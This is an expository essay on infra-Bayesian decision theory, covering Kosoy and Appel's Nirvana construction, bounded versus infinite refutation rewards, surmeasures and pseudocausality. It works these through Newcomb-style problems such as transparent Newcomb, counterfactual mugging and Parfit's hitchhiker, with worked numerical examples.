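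- **Two-boxing:** 0.9 × N + 0.1 × $1,000

Two-boxing is better when 0.8 × N exceeds $899,900, that is, when N exceeds $1,124,875. The agent then takes both boxes for a payoff that a perfect predictor will never let it collect, and leaves with $1,000. If N were added to the money instead of replacing it, any positive N would favour two-boxing, which is already $1,000 ahead.

More generally, let c(π) be the agent's probability that the predictor expected policy π, and V(π) the value of π when the prediction is correct. If every wrong prediction comes to light, the expected utility of π is

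c(π) × V(π) + (1 − c(π)) × N = N + c(π) × (V(π) − N).

When N is very large, the second term is a large negative number for any policy that the agent considers a likely prediction. The agent does best by making c(π) as small as possible, so it follows the policy it considers the least likely prediction. An agent that was 90% sure of a two-boxing prediction would one-box, but only because it considered one-boxing the less likely prediction.

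A large penalty reverses the effect, making the agent follow the policy it thinks the predictor most likely predicted. An agent that is 90% sure the predictor predicted one-boxing takes one box and gets $1 million. An agent that is 90% sure the predictor predicted two-boxing takes both boxes if the penalty exceeds $123,875, and gets $1,000. Both agents find that the predictor was right, so neither has a reason to change its initial beliefs.

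A moderate payoff N would solve Newcomb's problem for an averaging agent. If N lies between $1,000 and $1,000,000, one-boxing is better whichever prediction was made, so it is better whatever probability the agent assigns to each prediction. In general, N has to lie between the values of the best and second-best policies, and a designer who knew where to put it would already have solved the decision problem. Maximin doesn't require this tuning, because a sufficiently large N works whatever the other payoffs are.

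Making N infinite doesn't help the averaging agent either. Both 0.1 × ∞ and 0.9 × ∞ are infinite in ordinary arithmetic, so the agent cannot rank its options. *Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio, 2020) notes that attempts to extend expected utility theory to infinite values have produced many paradoxes, and proposes basing the theory on John Conway's surreal numbers, which include infinite quantities of different sizes. Nine tenths of an infinite surreal number is more than one tenth of it, so an agent using this arithmetic could rank its options, but it would prefer two-boxing.

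Chen and Rubio apply their theory to Pascal's Wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite heavenly reward outweighs any finite loss from believing in God. An averaging agent with Nirvana faces the same kind of wager, with the predictor's mistake in place of heaven. A familiar objection to the wager is that tossing a coin to decide whether to believe also has infinite expected utility, since it too gives some chance of heaven.

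These problems arise because the agent's probabilities for the predictions stay the same whichever action it considers. An evidential agent revises them for each action. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, this agent assigns probability 0.01 to defying the prediction whether it takes one box or two. The expected utility of each option therefore includes the same 0.01 × N, so any finite payoff cancels out. The evidential agent one-boxes with or without the payoff.

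### What an infinite reward costs

Maximin needs a large reward, and an infinite one is certain to be large enough. *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* shows, for an unreliable predictor, that an infinite reward makes the expected utility of a wrong prediction infinite if there is even a tiny chance of exposure. With a finite reward N, the designer has to know how small the probability of exposure, ε, might be. If a correct prediction is worth V to the agent, and a wrong one is worth v when it goes unnoticed, Murphy avoids the wrong one only if N is at least v + (V − v)/ε. For V = $1,000,000, v = $1,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of exposure, N would have to be about $999 billion. Any finite N is too small for some ε, unless the wrong prediction wouldn't hurt the agent anyway.

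The strength of the infinite reward is also the reason Kosoy and Appel exclude randomised policies, which have some chance of contradicting every deterministic prediction. Finite rewards show how the problem develops. Suppose that an agent in Newcomb's problem can one-box with any probability r, while the hard-coded policies remain deterministic. For N of at least $1,000,000, the worst case is highest when the two environments are worth the same, which happens at

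r = (N − $1,000) / (2N − $1,001,000).

| N | Best probability of one-boxing | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 100% | $1,000,000 |
| $1,001,000 | 99.9% | $1,000,001 |
| $10,000,000 | 52.6% | about $5.3 million |
| $1,000,000,000 | 50.02% | about $500 million |

At the lowest reward, the agent one-boxes for certain. As N grows, the agent gets closer to tossing a fair coin, and most of its expected value comes from contradicting predictions. When N is infinite, the agent values every r strictly between 0 and 1 equally, and prefers them all to one-boxing for certain. If the agent has a private source of randomness, a reward strong enough to catch unlikely mistakes also gives it an incentive to cause them.

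The infinite reward also complicates the mathematics. At intermediate steps, Kosoy and Appel use signed measures, in which some outcomes have negative weight. A negative weight on an infinite reward would make the agent's expected utility minus infinity, so they forbid negative weights on Nirvana and have to work around the exception in later definitions.

Mixing hypotheses causes a further difficulty, because an agent's prior is a mixture, and a mixture of hypotheses that contain Nirvana can violate one of the conditions that Kosoy and Appel place on a valid hypothesis. They solve this by removing Nirvana from each hypothesis, mixing what remains and then putting Nirvana back. They say the infinite version causes many small complications of this kind, and expect several to disappear if the reward is bounded. They still developed the infinite version first, because it covers a wider range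 of decision problems and they wanted to reproduce the choices of updateless decision theory.

### How much a bounded reward can do

In the bounded version, Nirvana gives the agent the highest ordinary reward at every later step. Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1, and let the agent discount the future by a factor γ below 1. Its utility is

U = (1 − γ) × (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

so a reward of 1 at every step gives a total utility of exactly 1. Kosoy and Appel consider this version more elegant and closer to learning theory. They warn that it may be too weak if the situation that tests a prediction is very improbable or lies far in the future.

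A short calculation shows how weak is too weak. Suppose a correct prediction gives the agent utility V, while a wrong one gives it a reward of v per step until the agent refutes it at time T. From then on, the reward is 1. The wrong prediction is worth (1 − γᵀ) × v + γᵀ if T is known. If T is uncertain, let D be the expected value of γᵀ, counting it as zero if the refutation never comes. D is a discounted probability of refutation, in which later refutations count for less. The wrong prediction is then worth

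v + (1 − v) × D.

Murphy has no reason to choose it if this is at least V, which requires

D ≥ (V − v) / (1 − v).

If V = 0.8 and v = 0.2 (again invented figures), the discounted probability of refutation must be at least 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. With a discount factor of 0.99, even a refutation that is certain to happen must come within 28 steps, since 0.99²⁸ ≈ 0.755 and 0.99²⁹ ≈ 0.747.

Missing the threshold does not always lead to a bad decision. If the refutation comes after 50 steps, the wrong prediction is worth about 0.68, so Murphy picks it and the agent undervalues its policy by 0.12. The agent will still follow this policy if the best alternative is worth 0.6. If the best alternative is worth 0.7, the agent will wrongly choose it over a policy that would have given it 0.8.

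The threshold also depends on the gap between V and the maximum utility of 1. If a correct prediction already gives the agent a utility of 1, D has to be 1 as well, and any delay or doubt makes the wrong prediction worse for the agent. A designer can widen this gap by shrinking all the real rewards. Dividing them by ten leaves the ranking of ordinary policies unchanged and makes Nirvana ten times as good as the best real outcome. In the example, V becomes 0.08 and v becomes 0.02, the threshold falls to about 0.061, and the agent has 277 steps instead of 28. Even smaller rewards would extend the deadline further, but they also bring back the incentive to randomise.

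The problems in *Formalizing Newcombian Problems* show that a bounded reward is often enough. In its version of XOR blackmail, an agent that pays has only a 1% chance of refuting a prediction that it will refuse. This low chance is harmless. An owner whom the blackmailer expects to refuse gets a letter only if the house has termites, so the wrong prediction would leave the paying agent better off, and Murphy would avoid it without any reward.

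Counterfactual mugging comes closer to the limit. With a $10,000 prize and a $100 payment, rescaling the outcomes to run from 0 to 1 gives a paying agent V = 0.5. If the environment hard-codes refusal, the agent refutes this on heads and receives nothing on tails, which rescales to v of about 0.01. The coin lands heads with probability 0.5, slightly above the threshold of about 0.495, so the bounded reward is just enough.

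It is not sufficient in a single round of a noisy game with transparent boxes, which *Formalizing Newcombian Problems* also works through. The agent sees whether the large box holds $1,000,000 before choosing. Omega fills the box if it expects the agent to take only that box upon finding it full. Otherwise, Omega fills it by mistake with probability ε. Consider an agent that takes one box when the large one is full and both when it is empty. If the environment hard-codes the policy of always taking both boxes, the agent can refute this only when Omega fills the large box by mistake.

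The largest possible prize is $1,001,000, so a correct prediction gives V of about 0.999 and an unrefuted wrong one gives v of about 0.001. The reward is too weak whenever ε is below the threshold, which is exactly 0.999. Those are also the only values of ε for which taking one box from a full pair is the better policy. Murphy then picks the wrong prediction, and the agent ranks that policy equal to always taking both boxes.

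Repetition strengthens the reward, because every round gives the agent another chance to refute the prediction. In *Formalizing Newcombian Problems*, a contradiction in any round reduces the whole run's loss to zero, including the rounds already played. With ε = 0.01, the one-boxing agent's worst-case average loss is 0.989 in a single round, about 0.37 over 100 rounds and about 0.04 over 1,000. Over 1,000 rounds, Murphy does best by mispredicting in only about a tenth of them, since more would make a contradiction too likely. An agent that always takes both boxes has a worst-case average loss of 0.989 regardless of the run's length, so over many rounds the agent learns to prefer one-boxing when the box is full.

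Patience has a similar effect in the discounted version, where Nirvana changes only later rewards. Suppose the agent has the same chance p of refuting a wrong prediction at every step. The threshold then becomes

p ≥ (1 − γ)(V − v) / (γ(1 − V)).

For V = 0.8 and v = 0.2, p must be at least about 3% when γ is 0.99, and about 0.3% when γ is 0.999. As γ approaches 1, any fixed p above zero is eventually enough, provided V is below 1. This does not hold when the agent can test the prediction only once, because D can never exceed the probability that the refutation happens at all. If that probability is below the threshold, the bounded reward fails for every discount factor.

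## Predictions that the agent never gets to refute

If the agent receives an infinite reward for refuting a wrong prediction, Murphy avoids any wrong prediction that the agent has some chance of refuting. If that chance is zero, even an infinite reward doesn't deter Murphy, because the agent never reaches the history in which it would receive the reward. Kosoy and Appel illustrate this limit with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes.

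### Transparent Newcomb

A small transparent box always holds $1. Omega, a perfect predictor, puts $100 in a large transparent box only if it expects the agent to take just that box after seeing that it is full. The agent looks at the boxes and then takes either the large one or both.

A policy specifies an action for a full box and an action for an empty one, so there are four deterministic policies. The table gives their payoffs under the Nirvana construction. The two policies that take one box when it is full share a column because hard-coding either of them has the same effect.

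| Agent's policy | Hard-coded: one if full | Hard-coded: both if full, one if empty | Hard-coded: always both | Worst case | Value if predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One if full, both if empty | $100 | ∞ | $1 | $1 | $100 |
| Always one | $100 | $0 | ∞ | $0 | $100 |
| Both if full, one if empty | ∞ | $0 | ∞ | $0 | $0 |
| Always both | ∞ | ∞ | $1 | $1 | $1 |

The construction fails in the first row. If the environment hard-codes "always both", Omega leaves the large box empty. The agent finds it empty and takes both boxes, as both its own policy and the hard-coded one prescribe. It would have refuted the prediction by leaving the $1 behind if the large box had been full, but it never sees a full box. Its worst case is therefore $1, the same as for an agent that always takes both. Maximin ranks these two policies equally, although the first earns $100 from a perfect predictor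 and the second earns $1. It ranks "always one", which would also earn $100, below both.

Let V(π′) again be the value of a policy π′ when Omega predicts it correctly. The worst case for a policy π is the lowest V(π′) among the policies π′ that π has no chance of contradicting when π′ is hard-coded as the prediction. In the original Newcomb's problem, π never contradicts itself but always contradicts the alternative, so its worst case is V(π). In the transparent version, "one if full, both if empty" never contradicts a hard-coded prediction of "always both", so its worst case is the value of "always both".

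### Pseudocausal and acausal problems

Kosoy and Appel call a problem *pseudocausal* if what happens does not depend on what the agent would do in situations of probability zero. Formally, suppose a distribution over histories can arise when the agent follows policy π. If a policy π′ differs from π only at histories with probability zero under that distribution, the same distribution must be able to arise when the agent follows π′.

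Transparent Newcomb violates the condition. The policy "always take both boxes" always leads to an empty box. The policy "take one box if full, both if empty" differs only when the box is full, yet it can never lead to an empty box. In *acausal* problems like this, a false prediction can keep the agent out of every situation that would refute it.

Most of the standard problems are pseudocausal. One example is *Death in Damascus*, in which Death predicts whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and waits for him in that city. In the version that Kosoy and Appel consider, the man can pay to choose the city by flipping a coin whose outcome Death cannot predict.

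If survival is worth $100 and the coin costs $1, going straight to either city is worth nothing and using the coin is worth $49. The Nirvana construction gives these values because the man has to go somewhere, and his journey tests the prediction.

| Problem | When the agent's action tests the prediction | Lowest chance of refuting a false prediction | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | At the boxes | 100% | Pseudocausal |
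| Death in Damascus, with a coin | On buying the coin or choosing a city | 100% | Pseudocausal |
| Counterfactual mugging | When the coin lands heads | 50% | Pseudocausal |
| XOR blackmail | When the letter arrives | 1% | Pseudocausal |
| Transparent Newcomb, error rate ε | When the large box is full | ε | Pseudocausal |
| Transparent Newcomb, no errors | When the large box is full | 0 | Acausal |

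The construction can handle some problems with a perfect predictor. Kosoy and Appel's rule of thumb is that it works when the agent has to make a bad situation worse to keep it from arising, but fails when the agent has to make a good situation worse to bring it about.

Ordinary blackmail is an example of the favourable kind. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 of damage, but only approaches people it predicts will pay. Once the demand arrives, refusing loses more than paying. If the environment hard-codes the prediction that the agent pays, a refuser receives the demand, contradicts the prediction and reaches Nirvana. If it hard-codes the prediction that the agent refuses, no demand arrives and the agent loses nothing. The worst case is $0 for a refuser and −$1,000 for a payer, so the agent refuses.

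The reverse happens in Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and offers a lift only if the traveller will pay once they reach town. By then the traveller is safe, so paying makes a good situation slightly worse. If the environment hard-codes the prediction that the traveller will refuse to pay, the driver leaves the traveller behind, and a traveller who would have paid never gets to town to prove it. Honest and dishonest travellers therefore have the same worst case, death in the desert.

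In both stories, some false predictions are never refuted. A blackmailer who mistakes a payer for a refuser never contacts the payer, but this mistake benefits the payer, so Murphy would not choose it. The hitchhiker has a problem because the unrefuted mistake is harmful.

On AXRP, Kosoy uses the term "effective pseudo-causality" for problems where such dependence runs only in the harmless direction. One example is a variant of transparent Newcomb that *Formalizing Newcombian Problems* calls "empty-box dependent". Omega leaves the large box empty only if it expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing it empty. If the large box holds $100 when full and the small box holds $1, the best policy is to take only the large box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full, which earns $101. If Omega shows this agent an empty box, the agent takes only that box, which earns nothing but refutes the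 prediction. Murphy therefore cannot use the empty box, and the construction gives the policy its correct value.

*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the series to which *Formalizing Newcombian Problems* belongs, makes pseudocausality a condition of its theorem on when the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as the best policy. The theorem uses a looser definition, which the empty-box version meets. It requires only an optimal policy such that any policy whose possible histories are all consistent with the optimal one is also optimal. Perfect transparent Newcomb does not meet even this looser definition.

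Whether the failure counts against infra-Bayesianism depends partly on which problems an agent can fairly be expected to solve. Anyone can invent an Omega that punishes a particular kind of agent, and no decision theory could do well against every such Omega. On AXRP, Kosoy recalls a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on these problems, that a fair environment should respond only to an agent's actions, not to the algorithm that produces them. Pseudocausality is a stricter standard, under which the environment can punish an agent for what the agent will do, or would do in a branch with positive probability, but not for what it would do in a branch with probability zero. Kosoy thinks this may be a good enough notion of fairness but is not sure.

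That standard is hard to accept in the hitchhiker case, because the driver has nothing against any kind of reasoning and only wants to be paid. Lenders who refuse customers they expect to default create the same situation. But real drivers and lenders make mistakes, and even rare mistakes change the mathematics.

### A predictor that sometimes errs

Suppose that the large box comes out full with probability ε whatever Omega expects, and that Omega otherwise follows the same rule as before. An agent that takes one box when the large box is full can now refute a hard-coded prediction of "always both". With probability ε, it sees a full box, contradicts the prediction and reaches Nirvana. Its expected utility in that environment is infinite, so Murphy chooses an environment where the agent gets $100. An agent that always takes both boxes expects $1 + $100 × ε, so one-boxing from a full box is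 the better policy if ε is below 0.99. Because the reward for Nirvana is infinite, the agent recognizes this even if ε is one in a billion.

A finite reward must be larger when errors are rarer. For an error rate of 1%, the earlier formula for an unlikely exposure gives a minimum of $9,901. As in the $1,000,000 version of this game, a reward no higher than the best real outcome is too weak for every ε at which taking one box from a full pair is the better policy.

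### Exploration with a record of the agent's intention

The agent can also supply the noise itself. Learning algorithms often take random actions to explore, and Kosoy and Appel use this exploration to give every prediction some chance of being tested.

Random actions alone would not help. If Omega expects the agent to take both boxes, the large box is empty, and an agent that acts randomly in front of an empty box still learns nothing about what it would do with a full one. The coin that triggers exploration has to affect the box as well. Kosoy and Appel therefore give the agent a model with the following steps:

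1. Omega predicts what the agent will *intend* to do with a full box and with an empty one.
2. A biased coin lands on "explore" with probability ε. If it does, the agent will do the opposite of what it intends.
3. Omega takes the coin into account and fills the large box if the predicted intention, reversed when the coin says "explore", is to take one box from a full pair.
4. The agent sees the boxes and forms an intention. If the intention differs from the prediction, the agent reaches Nirvana.
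5. Otherwise, the agent acts on its intention or, if exploring, does the opposite.

Suppose the environment hard-codes an intention to take both boxes in every case, while the agent intends to take one box if it is full. When the coin lands on "explore", Omega reasons that the agent will do the opposite of taking both, and fills the box. The agent sees the full box and intends to take only that one, which refutes the prediction that it would intend to take both.

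Filan was puzzled by this on AXRP because the exploring agent ends up taking both boxes, so its random action seems to confirm Omega's prediction. Kosoy answered that the prediction concerns the agent's intention, not its final action. An environment that compared Omega's prediction with the final action would miss the error, so the model has to record what the agent meant to do.

By exploring, the agent gives up about a dollar on average so that it can evaluate the right policy correctly. Suppose it explores 1% of the time (ε = 1%). An agent that intends to take only the large box, whatever it sees, gets $100 in 99% of cases. When it explores, Omega leaves the large box empty and the agent takes both, for $1, so its average is $99.01. An agent that always intends to take both boxes gets $1 in 99% of cases and $100 when it explores, for an average of $1.99.

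The repair also depends on what Omega can foresee. If Omega could foresee the agent's intention but not the coin, a false prediction would leave the box empty in both cases, and the agent would be no closer to refuting it.

### Infinitesimal probabilities

Both of these repairs need a positive probability of error. It is not enough for the agent to know that Omega's error rate is above 0 and at most 1%, because infra-Bayesianism works with closed sets, which include their limits. Error rates such as 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% approach zero, so the set must also include an error rate of zero.

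An agent that takes only the large box when it is full has infinite expected utility in environments that hard-code "always take both", as long as the error rate is positive. In the limit, where the error rate is zero, the agent always finds the large box empty and gets $1. Adding the limits to the set of environments therefore lets Murphy again choose the one environment that the noise was meant to exclude.

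Kosoy and Appel prevent this by replacing ordinary measures with *surmeasures*, which changes what counts as a limit. A surmeasure is a measure together with a label, "possible" or "impossible", for each history that ends in Nirvana. Any such history with positive probability must be labelled "possible". One with zero probability can also be labelled "possible", and Kosoy and Appel then write its probability as 0⁺, an infinitesimal amount. Murphy avoids any environment in which Nirvana is possible, even if its probability is only 0⁺.

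In the limit of the noisy environments, the agent now finds an empty box with probability 1, and with probability 0⁺ it finds a full one, takes it and reaches Nirvana. The label remains when the probability goes to zero, so this environment still counts as infinitely good and Murphy rejects it. The agent's worst case is therefore $100, which is the correct value.

Kosoy and Appel redefine the distance between two measures as the larger of the ordinary distance and γᵗ, where t is the length of the shortest Nirvana history that is possible under one measure and impossible under the other. In transparent Newcomb, the agent would reach Nirvana right after its first choice, so t is small and fixed. An environment where this can happen therefore stays at least a fixed distance from one where it cannot, however small the error rate gets. Kosoy and Appel prove that adding all the limits under this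 new distance produces exactly the surmeasures.

Surmeasures require the infinite reward, since an infinitesimal chance of a finite reward adds nothing to an expected value. However often an agent plays, its observations cannot distinguish a probability of 0⁺ from zero, so a designer has to supply the labels. Kosoy says on AXRP that surmeasures greatly complicate the mathematics and describes both surmeasures and exploration as "a little hacky". Exploration has an independent use in learning, but Kosoy knows of no deep philosophical reason for it here. Kosoy and Appel mention that one can avoid surmeasures by specifying directly which outcomes each policy may lead to, without requiring those outcomes to come from a set of ordinary environments.

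One reader saw the need for such repairs as a sign of a deeper problem. In this reader's view, infra-Bayesianism looks for actions that do well across a probability distribution, whereas transparent Newcomb calls for understanding how the agent's program logically determines what Omega does. Kosoy agreed in part, because an infra-Bayesian agent's beliefs must take a form that it could learn, and it cannot just be given a system of logical relationships. But Kosoy rejected the suggestion that the agent treats its environment as a black box, since its hypotheses can reflect the structure of the problem.

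### Predictions about the distant future

A refutation can also be postponed forever. The continuity condition of the Maximin UDT theorem prevents this. In the endlessly repeated Newcomb's problem, the condition lets Omega demand one-boxing for the next 100 rounds but not for every future round.

Under the 100-round rule, false predictions are exposed within 100 rounds. If Omega wrongly leaves the box empty for an agent that always one-boxes, it must expect the agent to two-box at some point in the next 100 rounds. The agent refutes this prediction by one-boxing in all of them.

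If Omega looks at every future round, the agent has no deadline for refuting the prediction. For each n, there is an environment that hard-codes a policy of one-boxing except in round n. The box is empty from the beginning, so an agent that always one-boxes gets nothing until round n, when it refutes the prediction and reaches Nirvana. But Murphy can choose n to be arbitrarily large. In the limit, the box is empty forever and the agent never refutes the prediction. A closed set has to include this limit, so the worst case for always one-boxing is zero.

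Surmeasures do not solve this problem. The distance between surmeasures depends on how soon Nirvana becomes possible, and γⁿ shrinks to zero as n grows, so an environment where Nirvana becomes possible only in the very distant future is close to one with no Nirvana at all. This is why Kosoy and Appel keep the continuity condition even for problems they handle with surmeasures.

The continuity condition also ensures that a best policy exists. Suppose Omega pays $1,000,000 today to any agent that will burn $100 at some point in the future, and the agent discounts later losses. Every policy that earns the million is worse than one that burns the money a round later, but an agent that postpones the loss forever does not get the million, so no policy is best. The continuity condition excludes this problem because Omega's payment today depends on whether the agent ever burns the money, however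 late.

### Weaker forms of pseudocausality

When refuting a prediction earns an infinite reward, it matters only whether a false prediction can be refuted, but when the reward is bounded, the probability of refuting it matters too. In 2021 Appel worked out how high that probability must be. In this version, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and refuting a prediction is worth 1. A problem is pseudocausal in the bounded sense if, under every utility function, an agent does at least as well when Omega mistakes its policy for a different one as when Omega predicts it correctly.

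This is a demanding condition. Appel gives an example that violates it, in which Anubis, the Egyptian god who judges the dead, predicts what an agent would do in some unlikely situation in the afterlife. Depending on his prediction, he either admits the agent to the afterlife or has it devoured. A wrong prediction can get the agent devoured, and the agent is very unlikely to get a chance to refute it.

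Appel's weaker condition, *x-pseudocausality*, applies the same test only to utility functions that never exceed x, a number above 0 and at most 1. Setting x to 1 gives back the full condition. When each policy leads to a set of ordinary probability distributions, the weaker condition is equivalent to an inequality. For any policies π and π′, and any distribution μ that can arise if Omega correctly predicts π,

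probability under μ of contradicting π′ ≥ x × (distance from μ to the nearest distribution possible for π′).

The distance is *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The left side is the probability that an agent following π′ refutes a prediction of π. The right side measures how much the false prediction changes what happens. A prediction can have large effects if the agent is likely to get a chance to refute it, but only small effects if it concerns a rare situation.

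In the story of Anubis, suppose that the critical situation arises for 1% of those in the afterlife, and that a favourable prediction guarantees admission. The condition then holds for x up to about 0.5 if an unfavourable prediction reduces the chance of admission to 99%, but only up to about 0.01 if it reduces the chance to 50%.

Appel proves that if a problem is x-pseudocausal and the agent's utilities lie between 0 and x, then allowing Omega to mispredict does not change the value of any policy. To use this result, a designer has to shrink the real rewards to fit below x.

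The inequality gives x = 1 for Newcomb's problem, 0.5 for counterfactual mugging and 0.01 for XOR blackmail. A low x does not always mean that the agent will decide badly, because the guarantee has to cover every utility function below x, including ones that nobody has. In XOR blackmail, for instance, the bounded reward works without rescaling.

In transparent Newcomb with an error rate of ε, the highest possible x is ε. For a 1% error rate, the designer would have to shrink the $101 outcome to a utility of 0.01, making a refutation worth $10,100, slightly more than the $9,901 that the direct calculation requires. With a perfect predictor, ε is zero, and no rescaling is enough.

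## Where the payoff comes from and whether it can be dropped

In the comments on a critical review of infra-Bayesianism, one reader doubted that the Nirvana construction explains anything about Newcomb's problem. The designer gives the impossible cases infinite value, and the minimum then ignores them, so the designer could just as well have removed them. The reader thought that adding an option only to ignore it makes it falsely appear that the agent has made a real decision. To the reader, the failure in transparent Newcomb seemed to confirm that the construction returns whatever the designer put in. The reader would have been more impressed if the infinite utility had arisen without the designer's help.

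### What to do with the remaining probability

In the original Newcomb's problem, a one-boxer's worst case is $1,000,000 whether the designer assigns infinite utility to the impossible $0 case or deletes it.

In counterfactual mugging, however, the contradiction occurs in only part of an environment. Suppose Omega expects the agent to refuse, but the agent's policy is to pay. The agent pays on heads, contradicting the prediction, and gets nothing on tails. If the designer excludes the heads history, the only remaining history has a payoff of $0 and a probability of one half. The designer still has to decide what value to assign to the whole environment.

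| Treatment of the missing half | Value of paying if Omega expects refusal | Worst case for paying |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale the rest to probability 1 | $0 | $0 |
| Count the missing half as $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Count the missing half as the best outcome, $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $499,950 |
| Discard the whole environment | None | $499,950 |

Refusing has a worst case of $0 under all four treatments. The first two therefore leave the agent indifferent between paying and refusing, while the last two, the bounded and infinite versions of Nirvana, lead it to pay. "Cross them out" is an incomplete instruction, and the obvious ways to complete it give the wrong answer here.

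### The value of a contradiction

Infra-Bayesianism gives a contradiction the highest value for a general reason. Learning something removes distributions from the agent's set, which can raise the worst case but never lower it.

To combine two pieces of information, the agent keeps only the distributions that satisfy both. If one source puts the probability of rain between 0.3 and 0.45 and another puts it between 0.6 and 0.8, no distribution satisfies both, so the set is empty. By convention, the minimum (strictly, the greatest lower bound) over an empty set is infinite. This fits the rule that removing distributions never lowers the worst case, since any finite value would be lower than the worst case of some non-empty set.

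If utilities have to lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is 1 instead. The belief that stands for a contradiction is called *bottom*, written ⊥, because it comes last when beliefs are ordered from the largest set to the smallest. With utilities in this range, bottom is equivalent to a single scaled distribution with a scale of 0 and an offset of 1, so no outcome has any probability and the agent is guaranteed a utility of 1.

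Appel connected bottom to Nirvana in 2021, after the original construction was public. Nirvana's reward should be infinite if utilities are unrestricted and 1 if they lie between 0 and 1. The 2020 version combined an infinite reward with utilities between 0 and 1, so Kosoy and Appel had to treat Nirvana as a special event with its own rules. Appel considers this mismatch the largest source of the earlier version's complications.

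### Conditioning turns excluded probability into utility

The same value appears when an agent conditions on an event. Let ψ(f) be the worst-case expected value of a utility function f under the agent's belief. Let L equal 1 for histories in which the event happens and 0 for all others. Appel's *1-update* on the event is

u(f) = ψ(L·f + (1 − L)·1).

Histories in which the event happens keep their utility, and all others get a utility of 1. Appel derives this rule from a simpler one, which leaves histories consistent with the event unchanged and replaces the rest with bottom. Bottom has utility 1 under every utility function, so the two rules are equivalent.

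More generally, an update can replace the 1 in the formula with any utility function g for histories outside the event. When an agent updates on an observation, g has to be its real utility function, because it still cares about the branches it didn't observe. This choice of g produces the offset b that made the agent pay in counterfactual mugging. When the agent updates on its own action or policy, Appel sets g to 1, arguing that once an agent has decided what to do, it no longer cares what would have happened if it had decided otherwise.

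Kosoy acknowledged to Filan in episode 14 of AXRP that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already described an equivalent update rule in terms of preferences between policies. The general rule therefore did not originate as a way to handle Omega. The choice of 1 for excluded actions needs a separate justification.

Appel defends it with an example that involves no predictor. Suppose an agent's belief contains two distributions, one giving an event probability 0.2 and the other 0.8. The event happens, and the agent's expected utility given the event is 0.5 under both.

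| Value of the excluded probability | Distribution that gave the event 0.2 | Distribution that gave the event 0.8 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If excluded probability counts as 0, the first distribution sets the worst case because it assigned the event a low probability. The agent would then give the most weight to the distribution that made the worse prediction. If excluded probability counts as 1, the distribution that made the better prediction sets the worst case.

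A distribution that gave the event a low probability can still set the worst case if the agent's expected utility given the event is low enough under it. Suppose the first distribution gave the event probability 0.2 and the second gave it 0.8, and the agent's expected utility given the event is 0 under the first and 0.9 under the second. After a 1-update, the values are 0.8 and 0.92, so the first distribution sets the worst case.

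With unrestricted utilities, excluded histories have infinite utility, which gives the *infinity-update*. This update removes every distribution that gave the event a probability below 1. In the example, it removes both distributions, leaving the agent with bottom. Appel considers it far more aggressive than the 1-update.

Neither update rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, this makes no difference to decisions, because rescaling doesn't change the ratios between probabilities. If two hypotheses each have a prior probability of 0.5 and give the event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, their weights after the update are 0.1 and 0.4. Rescaling turns these into 0.2 and 0.8, and the second is still four times the first. Appel leaves out the rescaling because the theory has to update a belief on several events separately and then combine the results,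 which doesn't work if each result has a different scale.

The 1-update can solve Newcomb's problem without a special reward for wrong predictions. Suppose the agent believes it will either take one box and get $1,000,000 or take both and get $1,000, and has Knightian uncertainty about which. With utilities scaled so that $1,001,000 is worth 1, these two histories are worth about 0.999 and 0.001.

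- **Updating on one-boxing:** The first history keeps its value of 0.999 and the second now counts as 1, so the worst case is 0.999.
- **Updating on two-boxing:** The first history now counts as 1 and the second keeps its value of 0.001, so the worst case is 0.001.

The agent takes one box. The designer has listed only the histories that can occur, as the critical reader recommended, and the payoff comes from conditioning. If excluded histories counted as 0 instead, both options would have a worst case of 0.

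This depends on the agent having Knightian uncertainty about its own action. If the agent had a single probability distribution over its actions, the 1-update would make unlikely actions look attractive.

### Destinies

The belief in this example describes whole histories, including what the agent does, and has no separate input for the agent's action. Appel calls this a *third-person* hypothesis. A *first-person* hypothesis takes the agent's policy or action as an input and returns what follows. Appel found that updating on the agent's behaviour, the most obvious way to turn a third-person hypothesis into a first-person one, automatically produces the Nirvana construction.

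This is easiest to see step by step. Let the hidden state of the world be a *destiny*, a complete sequence of the actions the agent will take and the observations it will receive. Write a destiny as aoh, where a is the next action, o is the observation that follows it and h is the rest of the sequence. When the agent acts, there are two possibilities:

- If the agent takes action a, it observes o, and the remaining destiny is h.
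- If the agent takes any other action, the result is ⊥.

In counterfactual mugging, Murphy chooses between two distributions over destinies. In one, the agent pays on heads and receives $1,000,000 on tails. In the other, it refuses on heads and receives nothing on tails. If Murphy chooses the second distribution and the coin lands heads, an agent that pays contradicts its destiny and reaches bottom. The agent can therefore prevent a bad destiny by being disposed to contradict it.

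To recover the original construction, Appel adds a state called Nirvana that the agent can never leave. An action that departs from the destiny now leads to Nirvana instead of bottom, and every history that contains Nirvana has a utility of 1, or infinity if utilities are unrestricted. Appel proves that every policy keeps the same value. (For technical reasons, the new model also lets Nirvana appear when the agent follows its destiny, but Murphy never chooses this.) On this account, Nirvana is a way of representing bottom as a state the agent can reach, rather than the hack it had seemed to be.

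The contents of the hidden state determine which decision problems a model can express.

| Hidden state | How the agent affects what happens | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|
| An environment with a response to every action | The environment responds to its actions | Causal |
| A destiny | Its actions contradict some destinies | Pseudocausal |
| A policy and a destiny that it could produce | Its policy rules out states that contain other policies | Acausal |

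A destiny is not enough for transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor. An agent that takes only the large box if it is full, and both boxes if it is empty, does not contradict the destiny of finding it empty and taking both.

If the state also contains the policy, the agent can update on its policy before it sees the boxes. Doing so rules out the state in which the policy is "always take both", even though both policies prescribe the same action in front of an empty box. In the only remaining state, the large box is full, so the agent's worst case is $100, which is correct.

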